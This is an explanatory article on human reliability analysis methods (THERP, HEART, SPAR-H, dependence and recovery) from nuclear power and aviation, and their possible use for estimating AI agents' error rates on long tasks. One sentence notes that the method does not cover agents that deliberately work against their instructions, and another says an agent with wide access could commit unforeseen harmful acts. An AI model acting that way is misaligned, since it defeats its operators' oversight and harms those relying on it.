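# Human Reliability Analysis from Nuclear Power and Aviation, Applied to AI Agents

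## What is human reliability analysis, and why apply it to AI agents?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a defined task. Engineers in the United States developed it, first for nuclear weapons and then for nuclear power stations, when most reliability calculations counted equipment failures but assumed that people made no errors. An analyst divides a task into steps, estimates the probability of error at each step, and combines these into a probability of failure for the whole task.

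An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many actions in pursuit of a goal. Like the operator of a reactor, anyone who gives an agent a long task wants to know how often things will go wrong and how high that rate could be.

### Why long tasks ought to fail

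Suppose a task has N necessary steps, and the operator does each one correctly with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance of finishing the task without error is then p^N. At p = 0.99, this chance drops just below one half at 69 steps, and over 1,000 steps it is about one in 23,000.

| Error probability per step | Steps at which success falls below one half | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
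|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 99% |

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives typical error probabilities for skilled human actions of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which are the top two rows of this table. Yet flight crews cross oceans and control-room shifts bring reactors up to power, and both jobs take thousands of steps if one counts every reading, switch and radio call. So p^N is a baseline, and the interesting question is why people do better.

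Part of the answer was already in the early mathematics. Alan Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, gave each type of error two probabilities: P, that the operator makes the error, and F, that the error then causes the system to fail. Over n operations the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − FP)^n

If every error is fatal, F equals 1 and the formula reduces to the baseline. If nine in ten errors are harmless or caught in time, F is 0.1, and an operator with the same 1-in-100 error rate completes the 69-step task about 93% of the time.

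The formula also assumes that the operations are independent, as Swain noted in a footnote. He told analysts to drop the exponent where this assumption would distort the result too much, but admitted that they often assume independence while knowing it is false, because the answer is accurate enough for the purpose. Linked errors can make the true reliability higher or lower than the estimate. If an operator who starts well tends to continue well, a long task succeeds more often than p^N implies. If the operator's errors are linked to those of the person checking the work, the check catches fewer errors than it would if the two were independent. Swain's example was a radio operator who misreads a five-digit code with probability 0.002 while a colleague monitors. Treating the two as independent means squaring 0.002, which gives 0.000004. Swain instead assumed, from studies of factory inspectors,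 that the monitor would miss 15% of errors, which gives 0.0003, or 75 times as many undetected mistakes.

Even the assumption that p is constant may not hold for AI agents, since some measurements suggest that an agent's error rate changes during a task.

### What the terms mean

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define human reliability as the probability that people successfully perform the activities a system needs from them. This includes doing the required thing within the required time and doing nothing extra that would harm the system. Swain later defined HRA as "any method by which human reliability is estimated", and Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) still use that wording in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*.

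The basic measure is the human error probability:

human error probability = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

If operators misread a certain gauge three times in 1,000 readings, the human error probability for that reading is 0.003. The figure applies to one defined action under stated conditions, not to a person in general. Swain and Guttmann avoided the older phrase "human error rate" because some readers took a rate to mean errors per hour. Where no count exists, the analyst may borrow a figure from a similar task or rely on expert judgment, and their handbook still uses the term human error probability for the result. Readers of HRA tables therefore have to check which entries come from counts and which from judgment.

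"Error" is also a technical term here. It means an action outside the limits the system can tolerate, and it implies no blame. Swain and Guttmann held that most errors in a well-defined workplace come from the situation, such as badly written procedures or similar labels on adjacent controls, and relatively few come from the person's character. They counted it as an error when an operator knowingly departs from the procedure because they believe another way is better, but they excluded actions meant to do harm.

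HRA is usually part of a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often a plant or system will suffer serious harm from the failure probabilities of its parts. The assessment traces sequences of events, and at each point something either works or fails. Engineering data supply the probability that a pump fails, and HRA supplies the probability that an operator fails to open a valve. Simon French, of Manchester Business School, observes that early HRA treated the human like any other component in the system. That is a crude view of a person, but the calculation needs a single probability for each human action, just as it does for the pump.

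### From weapons to reactors

Sandia Corporation, which worked on the reliability of US nuclear weapons, was estimating the effect of human errors on a weapon system by the early 1950s. Swain joined as a human factors engineer in 1961 and presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in November 1962. A 1963 monograph set out its mathematics. Sandia had little data from the start. It used figures that other researchers had compiled, largely from laboratory experiments, and applied a correction factor for the difference between laboratory and field. Swain argued that these rough numbers were better than guesses by engineers with no training in human behaviour, or the silent assumption that people never fail.

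Human reliability analysis (HRA) moved into nuclear power through the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the risk of accidents at American commercial reactors. Swain and Guttmann did its human reliability work. According to Boring, in *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*, it was the first widely available public guidance on HRA. But it printed only summaries, and readers had trouble seeing where the probabilities came from. Swain and Guttmann wrote their handbook partly to fill that gap.

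In March 1979, while the handbook was being written, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident strengthened the call for regulators to base decisions on calculated risk. Drawing on the accident, the handbook's 1980 draft noted that people had started accidents and made them worse, but had also limited them. This matters for the compounding problem because an analysis that counts only operators' failures will miss the problems they fix.

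The final version of the THERP handbook appeared in 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278, and Boring calls it a watershed. Later methods, of which a 2009 review counted 39, either refine THERP or try to fix its faults. The shortage of data persisted. Swain told Boring he was disappointed by the failure to gather more hard figures for human tasks, and that nobody should have treated the handbook's tables as fixed.

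### What aviation does differently

Aviation has its own tradition of numerical safety targets, which it applies mainly to machines. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to makers of large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

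The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems, or one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of that rate.

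The FAA states that quantitative assessments of the probabilities of crew errors "are not currently considered feasible", so aircraft safety analyses do not include them. Where a design is safe only if the pilots notice a warning and act on it, the manufacturer has to verify that the system gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Pilots and human factors specialists review the case, and simulator or flight tests may have to confirm their view. If they accept the case, the safety analysis assumes that the pilots respond correctly. If they do not, the manufacturer changes the task or the equipment. In effect, the analysis treats the probability of crew error as either zero or unacceptable, whereas nuclear analysts estimate it.

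Airlines support the assumption by other means. They train crews in simulators throughout their careers and send observers on ordinary flights to see what crews actually do. The industry is still interested in predicting crew errors, and in December 2024 a working group submitted the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. But the certification of airliners has no close equivalent to the nuclear industry's practice of looking up a probability for each human action. This matters for AI agents because aviation shows that an industry can reach very high reliability without a trusted error probability for its operators, provided it designs the system around them and keeps monitoring how they work.

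### The agent in the operator's place

The phrase "HRA and AI" covers several ways that AI can be involved in HRA. Suppose an operator must open a valve during an emergency. An analyst might use a language model to help break that task into steps or to search incident reports for similar errors. Here the analyst uses AI as a tool, but is still analyzing the operator's reliability.

Alternatively, the operator might have an AI system that recommends which valve to open. The analyst is still estimating a human error probability, but the human's job has changed. Skogstad and colleagues point out that existing methods have no category for such a system, that any analysis of a system that keeps learning is soon outdated, and that people who supervise a usually reliable machine may lose the skill and alertness needed to step in. They expect hazardous industries to keep a human in the decision loop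 for the near future. Once no human is in the loop, they write, there are no human actions left to assess for reliability.

The remaining possibility is that an agent opens the valve itself. No human action is left, as Skogstad and colleagues say, but the agent's action can still go wrong, and a risk assessment still needs the probability that it does. Applying HRA to the agent means treating it as the operator by listing its steps, estimating an error probability for each, and asking which conditions raise that probability and who or what would catch the mistake.

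There are good reasons to think HRA could work for AI agents. It needs only a task that divides into steps and a way to count errors against opportunities for error, and an agent's action log supplies both. Missing data, a long-standing problem for HRA, is also less of an obstacle with agents. Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explained to Boring and others that the errors HRA studies are so rare that researchers would have to test many more people, or test them for much longer, to see any. An agent can attempt the same task thousands of times, at little cost and without remembering the previous attempt.

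There are also reasons to doubt that HRA will work for AI agents. Its tables describe trained adults, and there is no reason to expect a language model to have the same error probabilities or respond to time pressure in the same way. A company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year, and each new model could make the error rates measured for the old one obsolete. Swain and Guttmann also called extraneous acts, the harmful things an operator does that no procedure mentions, the weak link of their method, because an analyst cannot foresee them all. An agent with access to a company's files and accounts could commit many such acts. HRA also excludes deliberate harm, so it covers agents that try to do the task and fail, but not agents that work against their instructions on purpose.

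### Two tests for a usable model

An HRA of agents would be worth doing if it passed two tests. One is prediction: given the steps of a task the agent has not yet tried, the analysis should predict roughly the failure rate that later trials find. Fitting a formula to tasks already run does not meet this standard. Prediction is hard because small mistakes in the estimated error probability of a step compound over a long task. Swain claimed only that Sandia's studies were accurate to within a factor of five. If an analyst puts the error probability at 1 in 1,000 per step and the truth is 1 in 200, the predicted success rate for a 100-step task is 90% and the real one is 61%. For a 1,000-step task, the figures are 37% and less than 1%.

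The other test is whether HRA can give a trustworthy upper limit on the failure rate. Someone deciding whether to let an agent operate a valve or move money may care less about the best estimate than about the worst rate the evidence still allows. For fairly common failures, plain testing can provide this limit, using the same arithmetic as the baseline. An agent that fails one run in 100 has slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 299 independent runs without a failure, so 299 clean runs justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, as long as the runs resemble the real work. Showing that the rate is below one in a million this way would take about three million clean runs. Low limits on long or dangerous tasks therefore have to come from a calculation that combines evidence about the parts of the task, which is what HRA was meant to do for reactors.

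A model could pass one test and fail the other. It might predict average failure rates well but miss the rare situation in which all the safeguards fail at once, or it might give a limit that always holds but is too loose to guide decisions.

Swain and Guttmann claimed less for their nuclear handbook than either test requires. They gave ranges with their estimates, so an entry might read 0.01 with bounds of 0.002 and 0.02, and they put the chance of the true value lying outside the range at about 10%. But many of those ranges rested on the same expert judgment as the estimates. They thought their probabilities were adequate for comparing arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

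## How does the method divide a task into steps and put a number on each?

An analyst using THERP breaks a job into actions, lists the ways each could go wrong, looks up a probability for each error and adjusts it for the conditions. Bell and Swain (1983) work through a complete example in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, which accompanies the final version of the handbook. In the example, an imaginary plant's reactor has a small leak in its cooling system. The operators have diagnosed it correctly and taken the immediate actions, and about an hour later they are following the rest of the emergency procedure. One of the three licensed operators goes out to set valves elsewhere in the plant, and the analyst estimates how likely the two still in the control room are to get the remaining steps wrong.

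### From a procedure to a list of errors

The engineers responsible for the wider risk assessment mark the parts of the procedure that matter to safety. The human reliability analyst then visits the plant and goes through those parts with an operator, at the control panels if possible, asking questions until the analyst could do the job or at least follow everything the operator does. Reading the procedure is not enough because it doesn't show everything operators do. At the plant Bell and Swain describe, "verify" means to check a valve and move it if it is in the wrong position. The operators there also say they know the cooldown procedure so well that they would never open it, although the emergency procedure refers them to it.

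The analyst turns these notes into a task analysis, a table with a row for each action. Each row records the equipment, what the operator has to do, which display shows whether it worked, where everything is, and which errors are likely. The operator might leave the action out (an error of omission) or do it wrongly (an error of commission), for example by choosing the wrong switch, turning the right switch the wrong way or misreading a dial.

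The plant's layout determines which errors of commission go into the table. Four switches control the valves that inject water into the leaking system at high pressure. Coloured tape separates them from the rest of the panel, so Bell and Swain thought it unlikely that an operator would miss the whole group. But a similar switch sits beside the last of the four, so they listed one selection error, in which the operator moves three of the correct switches and the neighbouring one. They listed no selection error for a valve in a stairwell because there is no other valve there to confuse it with. Bell and Swain advise analysts who are unsure whether an error is plausible to keep it and see later whether it changes the result. Analysts rarely work out what the wrongly chosen switch would do to the plant.

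For the control-room part of the procedure, the list comes to 27 possible errors.

### The event tree

The analyst puts the errors in the order in which they could happen and draws them as an HRA event tree. Each possible error is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right. Take a job with two steps, and write a and b for the probabilities of doing each correctly and A and B for the probabilities of getting each wrong. If either error is enough to fail the job, then

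probability of success = a × b

probability of failure = A + (a × B)

Here b is the probability of doing the second step correctly given that the first went well, so every number below the first fork is conditional on what came before. Once an operator makes an error that causes the task to fail, the analyst need not follow that branch. A long tree is therefore a single line of successes with failures branching off to the right. Its success probability is the product of the success probabilities at each step, which equals p^N when all N steps have the same probability p.

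The system engineers then decide which errors would do harm. In the example, they judged that 16 of the 27 would not cause the system to fail. They set aside two more for separate study, because wrongly cutting back the injected water had been part of the accident at Three Mile Island. This is a coarse version of Swain's 1963 formula, with F, the probability that an error causes a failure, set to 1 for the remaining nine errors and to 0 for the 16.

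### Looking up the numbers

For each error, the analyst finds the closest description in the handbook's tables and takes its nominal error probability. The tables for omissions are organized by the kind of instruction the operator is following. In a written procedure of more than ten steps with no boxes to tick, the operator has a 0.01 chance of leaving out any given step, whatever the step involves. The tables for commissions are organized by equipment. The probability of misreading a number is 0.001 on a digital display, 0.003 on a dial and 0.006 on a paper chart recorder. The probability of picking the wrong switch from a row of similar ones is 0.003, or 0.001 if the panel groups the switches by function.

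These are the nine errors that count in Bell and Swain's example, with the correction for stress that they went on to apply.

| Possible error | Nominal error probability | Multiplier for stress | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget to monitor coolant pressure and temperature | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Misread pressure on chart recorder | 0.006 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Misread temperature on digital display | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
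| Misread graph of safe pressures and temperatures | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Forget to start the cooldown | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Forget to respond to falling level in water tank | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Misread tank level on dial | 0.003 | 5 | 0.015 |
| Choose wrong valve switches | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Turn valve switches the wrong way | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 |

Multiplying out the nominal values gives one operator a 94.9% chance of making none of the nine errors, so the chance of failure is about 5%. With the corrected values, it is about 15%. Bell and Swain thought a second operator would catch about half of the first one's errors, which lowered their estimate to about 8%.

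Swain and Guttmann drew the tabulated values from nuclear plants, simulators, the process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Little of the data came from reactor operators at work. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the estimates extrapolate from tasks outside nuclear power, but they argue that the behaviour is similar. For example, someone reading a dial in a chemical works gets the same kind of cue and makes the same kind of response as someone reading a dial in a control room. They tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find any. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept looking for such data, and a more recent NRC compilation organises findings from the research literature into numbered tables for analysts, including one for the combined effect of several conditions.

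Most entries in the tables concern people following rules, and Bell and Swain say there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision. For diagnosing what has gone wrong, they refer the analyst to a separate model in the handbook, in which the probability of failure depends on the time since a clear warning. The median estimate is 0.1 after ten minutes, 0.01 after twenty and 0.001 after thirty. The model covers the control-room team as a whole and does not divide the diagnosis into steps.

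### How uncertain is each number?

Most entries have an error factor, usually 3. The analyst divides the value by it to get a lower bound and multiplies by it to get an upper bound, so a value of 0.01 with an error factor of 3 ranges from about 0.003 to 0.03. The handbook treats the value as the median of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. It treats the bounds as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles, though they are judgments and not statistical confidence limits.

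Risk assessments usually need the average probability, which in a lognormal distribution is higher than the median:

mean = median × exp(½ × (ln EF ÷ 1.645)²)

where EF is the error factor. At an error factor of 3 the mean is 25% above the median, and at 10 it is 2.7 times the median. An analyst who enters medians where the calculation needs means will understate the risk, and will understate it most for the errors that are least well understood.

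To see how far the uncertainty could move the result, the analyst can set every error probability to its upper bound and then to its lower bound. In the example, with no correction for stress, the failure probability rises from 5% to 15% at the upper bounds and falls to under 2% at the lower bounds. All nine estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless the mistakes share a cause, such as an analyst who misjudged the plant. The range also covers only the errors the analyst listed.

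### Correcting for stress and skill

A nominal error probability applies when the plant is running as usual, nobody is wearing protective clothing, the control room is adequately lit and quiet, and the staff are qualified and have been in their jobs for at least six months. Where the real situation differs, the analyst adjusts the number for performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make errors more or less likely. If a panel's labels are unusually bad, for example, the analyst raises the probability towards its upper bound. The tables already account for some of these factors, such as whether a display is a chart recorder or digital.

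Stress and skill affect nearly every step, so Swain and Guttmann gave them their own multipliers. They distinguish step-by-step work, such as turning a switch when the procedure calls for it, from dynamic work, such as watching several readings and deciding how to respond.

| Level of stress and type of task | Experienced operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (too little to do) | × 2 | × 2 |
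| Optimum, step-by-step | × 1 | × 1 |
| Optimum, dynamic | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high, step-by-step | × 2 | × 4 |
| Moderately high, dynamic | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high, step-by-step | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high, dynamic | probability set to 0.25 | probability set to 0.5 |

Bell and Swain assumed experienced operators under moderately high stress, because the operators were still working through an emergency procedure an hour after the leak began. The multipliers of 2 and 5 in the table of nine errors come from this assumption. The operator setting valves elsewhere in the plant also had to wear protective clothing, for which the handbook doubles the error probability again. This operator had to remember three things from spoken instructions, each with a nominal omission probability of 0.01, which rose to 0.04 after both corrections. Bell and Swain note that some analysts might find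 doubling the probability twice too pessimistic.

In the example, moderately high stress raises the failure probability from 5% to 15%, about as much as moving all nine nominal values to their upper bounds. The analyst chooses the stress level once, largely by judgment, and that choice can matter as much as all the numbers from the tables together.

Design can matter just as much. Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of course slides, quotes a value of 0.5 from the 1980 handbook for turning a control the wrong way under stress when it works opposite to what people expect. For an ordinary two-position switch, the 1983 tables suggest 0.0001. (Bell and Swain used its upper bound, 0.001, to keep the error visible in their tree.)

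A calculation like this is also easiest to defend when it compares designs, because many of the doubtful assumptions are the same for each design. Bell and Swain estimated the effect of replacing the chart recorder with a digital display and redrawing the graph to make it easier to read. In a calculation that also included the second operator and an alarm on the water tank, the two changes together cut the estimated failure probability from 7.3% to 4.2%.

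### HEART: one task, a few bad conditions

A full THERP analysis takes a long time. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in Britain in 1985, takes much less work. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a short list of generic descriptions instead of building a tree. Each description has a nominal error probability, ranging from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for responding to a command with the help of an accurate automated supervisor.

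The analyst then picks out the error-producing conditions, HEART's name for performance shaping factors that make things worse. Each has a maximum effect, which is the most it could multiply the error probability. Since the condition is seldom present at full strength, the analyst also judges what proportion of the effect applies, from 0 to 1:

human error probability = generic value × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1] × ...

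with one bracket for each condition. At a proportion of 0 the bracket equals 1 and nothing changes. At a proportion of 1 it equals the full effect.

Suppose a newly qualified technician has to do a routine, rapid, well-practised job that needs little skill. The generic value for this kind of job is 0.02. The technician has too little time to notice and correct mistakes. This condition has a maximum effect of 11, and the analyst judges that 0.4 of it applies. Inexperience has a maximum effect of 3, and the analyst judges that 0.5 of it applies.

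- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- Human error probability: 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.2

The technician will fail about one time in five, ten times the generic rate. Most of the increase comes from the judgment that 0.4 of the time-shortage effect applies. An analyst who judged that share to be 0.2 would get a failure probability of 0.12, and one who judged it to be 0.8 would get 0.36.

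Multiplying the brackets also treats the conditions as separate causes, so if someone is short of time because of inexperience, the same weakness may be counted twice. The formula can also give a "probability" above 1. At full strength, the two conditions above would give 0.02 × 11 × 3 = 0.66, and a third condition with an effect of 2 would raise the result to 1.32.

### SPAR-H: two starting values and eight factors

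The NRC's analysts needed a quick, uniform method to use across many plants. The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H), whose manual dates from August 2005, has only two starting error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and 0.001 for action (carrying out something already decided). If a task involves both, the analyst works out each probability and adds them.

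The analyst rates the situation on eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a fixed multiplier, such as 2 for high stress, 5 for a highly complex task, and 5 for procedures that exist but are poor. Some multipliers lower the estimate, such as 0.5 for highly trained staff. The NRC has also issued a step-by-step guide for analysts who have detailed information about a particular plant.

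Boring and Blackman, at Idaho National Laboratory, traced SPAR-H's multipliers to their sources and found that most came from THERP. The multiplier for high stress, for example, matches the one in Swain and Guttmann's table for experienced staff doing step-by-step work. If SPAR-H and THERP agree on a task, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Unlike HEART, SPAR-H has a correction that stops the result from exceeding 1. It applies when three or more of the eight factors are unfavourable. If p is the starting value and M the product of all eight multipliers,

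human error probability = (p × M) ÷ (p × (M − 1) + 1)

Take a diagnosis under high stress, in a highly complex situation, with poor procedures. The other five factors are normal, so M is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. Simple multiplication would give 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. With the correction, the answer is

0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 49 + 1) = 0.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 0.34

The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 50 gives 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 0.34. Odds can grow without limit, but the corresponding probability stays below 1 however many things are wrong. When errors are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the correction makes little difference.

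The rule of three can lower the estimated chance of failure when conditions get worse. If the procedures are incomplete (a multiplier of 20) and the task is highly complex (5), there are only two unfavourable factors, so the analyst multiplies 0.01 by 100 and gets 1, or certain failure. Adding high stress brings in the correction, and the estimate drops to 0.67. The drop comes entirely from the change of formula.

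### How large is a step?

In all three methods, the analyst chooses what to count as one action before looking up a number, and that choice changes the answer. The usual techniques for dividing up a task do not determine what counts as one action. In hierarchical task analysis, for example, the analyst splits a goal into subtasks and then into smaller ones, and Annett (2003) writes in *Hierarchical task analysis* that this can go on "to any desired level of detail". One common rule is to stop when the probability of failing at a subtask, multiplied by the severity of the consequences, is low enough to accept. That helps someone designing a training course, but it is circular for someone trying to find the probability.

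Bell and Swain stop dividing a task when they reach something the system needs done as a whole, or something the operator thinks of as a single job. They interview operators partly to learn what operators count as one job. For example, the operator outside the control room has ten valves to set or check in and around one group of pump rooms, and operators said they thought of this as one job. Bell and Swain therefore gave all ten valves a single omission error, assuming that an operator who remembers to go there will attempt everything that needs doing there.

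Had they counted the valves separately at the same nominal value of 0.01, the chance of omitting at least one would have been 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6% instead of 1%. After the corrections for stress and protective clothing, the figures would be 34% and 4%. The plant and the operator are the same in both calculations. The mistake in the larger figure is to take a number that describes forgetting a whole job and apply it to each piece of the job. If a unit with error probability q really did consist of k equal and independent pieces, the right value for each piece would be

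1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

which for ten valves and q = 0.01 is about 0.001. But the handbook has no tables for pieces of that size, and the pieces are not independent anyway, because an operator who forgets the pump rooms forgets all ten valves together.

Dividing a task too coarsely can leave out errors and make the estimated failure probability too low. The line in the procedure about coolant pressure and temperature could be treated as a single step with a 1% chance of omission. But Bell and Swain found that the operator also has to read a chart recorder, a digital display and a graph. Adding the three reading errors raises the nominal failure probability for that line to 2.7%, or 10% under stress.

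SPAR-H is coarser still. An analyst who treated the whole control-room example as one diagnosis and one action under high stress would get 0.02 + 0.002 = 0.022. The THERP calculation gives 0.15 for one operator and about 0.08 with the second operator included. Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about the conditions, and the analyst could raise the SPAR-H estimate by applying other multipliers. But much of it arises because the THERP calculation includes nine opportunities for error and the SPAR-H calculation includes two.

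Bell and Swain say that the right level of detail is a matter of judgment. Their guiding rule is that the analyst should be able to reconstruct the reason for each number later. The level also depends on what the risk assessment needs, since an engineer who wants the probability that one particular valve stays shut cannot use a figure for the whole emergency.

An AI agent's action log divides the work into tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, but a tool call may not correspond to a unit of the task. Ten calls might serve one purpose and succeed or fail together, like the ten valves. If an agent makes 200 calls in the course of 20 subtasks, an error probability of 1% per subtask gives it an 82% chance of finishing without error, while 1% per call gives it 13%. Asking the agent which calls form one job would be a poor substitute for interviewing an operator, because its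 answer may not match how its errors cluster. The analyst can check the clustering directly by running the agent many times and seeing which calls tend to fail together. Whatever unit the analyst picks, the error rate and the number of steps have to use the same one.

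## How does it count errors that are linked, and errors that are caught?

Most links between errors are looser than the one between Bell and Swain's ten valves. A colleague who checks the operator's work will catch some mistakes and miss others, and the analyst has to estimate how many. THERP accounts for this through dependence, the degree to which failure at one action raises the chance of failure at the next action or by a checker.

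Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position with probability 0.003, and a checker misses a wrongly set valve with probability 0.1. The valve stays wrong only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003. If the checker repeats every mistake the operator makes, the probability is 0.003, the same as with no check.

### Five levels of dependence

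Swain and Guttmann put three levels between these extremes. In the table, N is the probability of failing at the second action if it stood alone, and the formula gives the probability of failing at it after the first has failed.

| Dependence | Formula | Checker misses the error | Valve stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.00044 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.00069 |
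| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.00165 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

The five formulas are versions of a single one, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out:

probability of the second failure, given the first = d + (1 − d) × N

Here d is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read the formula is that the checker repeats the operator's failure in a fraction d of cases and works independently in the rest.

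Training the checker to be more careful may therefore do little good, and making the check more independent would help far more. If the checker's own error probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of a wrong valve falls tenfold under independence, from 0.0003 to 0.00003. Under high dependence it falls only from 0.00165 to 0.0015.

The effect grows with the number of actions. Swain and Guttmann give an example of three tasks with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the tasks are independent, the chance of failing all three is 0.000000015, which they call "unbelievably low" for most human activities. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the chance is about 0.00003, nearly 1,800 times as large. For each task, their model considers only the influence of the task immediately before it because, they argue, that task usually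 has the most influence and the data do not justify a finer model.

Linked errors also make an error-free run more likely, because the dependence formulas apply to success as well as failure. An operator who makes independent errors at a rate of 0.003 per step completes 100 steps without error 74% of the time. With high dependence between each step and the next, this rises to 86%. But Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure once the operator has begun the task and is using the instructions. Dependence in THERP therefore does little to explain why people get through long procedures.

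The formulas give different results depending on which task comes first. With high dependence between two tasks whose error probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the chance of failing both is 0.005 if the more error-prone task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. Failing both tasks can't be more likely than failing the easier one, so a joint probability of 0.005 implies that the easier task fails at least five times as often as its tabulated value of 0.001. The valve example avoids this problem because the check is the more error-prone action and comes second.

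### Choosing a level

The best way to find the degree of dependence is to compare how often people fail the second task after failing the first and after succeeding at it. This requires records of people doing both tasks many times, which nuclear plants rarely have. Without such records, the analyst makes a judgment. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two actions are close together in space or time, when they serve the same function, or when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. If two levels of dependence seem equally plausible, the analyst takes the higher one.

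Someone checking their own tax return illustrates the levels of dependence. If they add a column of figures again in the same direction, the check is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it upwards instead makes dependence low but not zero, because a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 may fool the same person twice. If they wait a day and start afresh, the arithmetic is practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, they will probably misread it the same way the next day, so dependence remains high or complete. The right level depends on the kind of error as well as on who checks and when.

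In SPAR-H, analysts assess the dependence between two actions by checking whether the same crew does both, whether they are close in time and in the same place, and whether the crew gets additional cues in between. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that these factors matter mainly as signs of a shared wrong belief. If an operator understands the situation but turns the wrong switch by accident, a later error is no more likely than before. But if the operator has misdiagnosed the situation, every action that follows from the diagnosis is likely to be wrong until new information changes the operator's mind.

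They also warn against counting the same cause twice. If high stress makes both errors more likely, and the analyst has already raised both probabilities to account for it, adding dependence because of stress would overstate the risk.

For the valve, a checker who stands beside the operator, trusts them and fills in no form would probably be rated as highly dependent. Someone who comes later with a separate list of correct positions might be rated as having low dependence. If the operator and checker both work from a document that gives the wrong position, dependence is complete. The 0.003 is then wrong too, because an operator who follows the document will set the valve wrongly nearly every time.

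### Where the percentages come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the three intermediate values, for low, moderate and high dependence, because they gave believable answers. An earlier version set them at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from independence to certain failure. With those values, moving from zero to low dependence between two tasks, each with an error probability of 0.01, raised the chance of failing both from 0.0001 to 0.0025. Swain and Guttmann thought this increase was much too large, so they changed the values to 5%, 15% and 50%, which they called "interim values". Analysts still use them unchanged more than forty years later.

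Yang and Park have begun to estimate d from experiments. They had student operators raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power and counted how often two actions both failed. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. Other things being equal, actions in different areas of the display were less dependent than actions in the same area. Whether two actions were on the same page of the procedure made no significant difference.

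These estimates are probably too high. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and no pair without a joint failure is listed. Yang and Park also set N to 0.001, SPAR-H's starting value for an action, although the students failed the first action of a pair in 6% to 33% of trials. For the pair with the lowest estimate, the students failed the second action 20% of the time after failing the first. If N for that action were 0.1, the degree of dependence would be about 11%, not 20%.

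### Errors that someone catches

A checker is one kind of recovery factor, which is anything that lets people notice and correct an error before it does harm. Other recovery factors include alarms, walk-round inspections and later steps that expose the mistake. In the HRA event tree, the analyst adds a fork to the failure branch, where the path returns to the line of successes if someone catches the error and otherwise continues towards failure. To find the probability that the error goes uncorrected, the analyst multiplies the probability of the original error by the probability of missing it at each fork.

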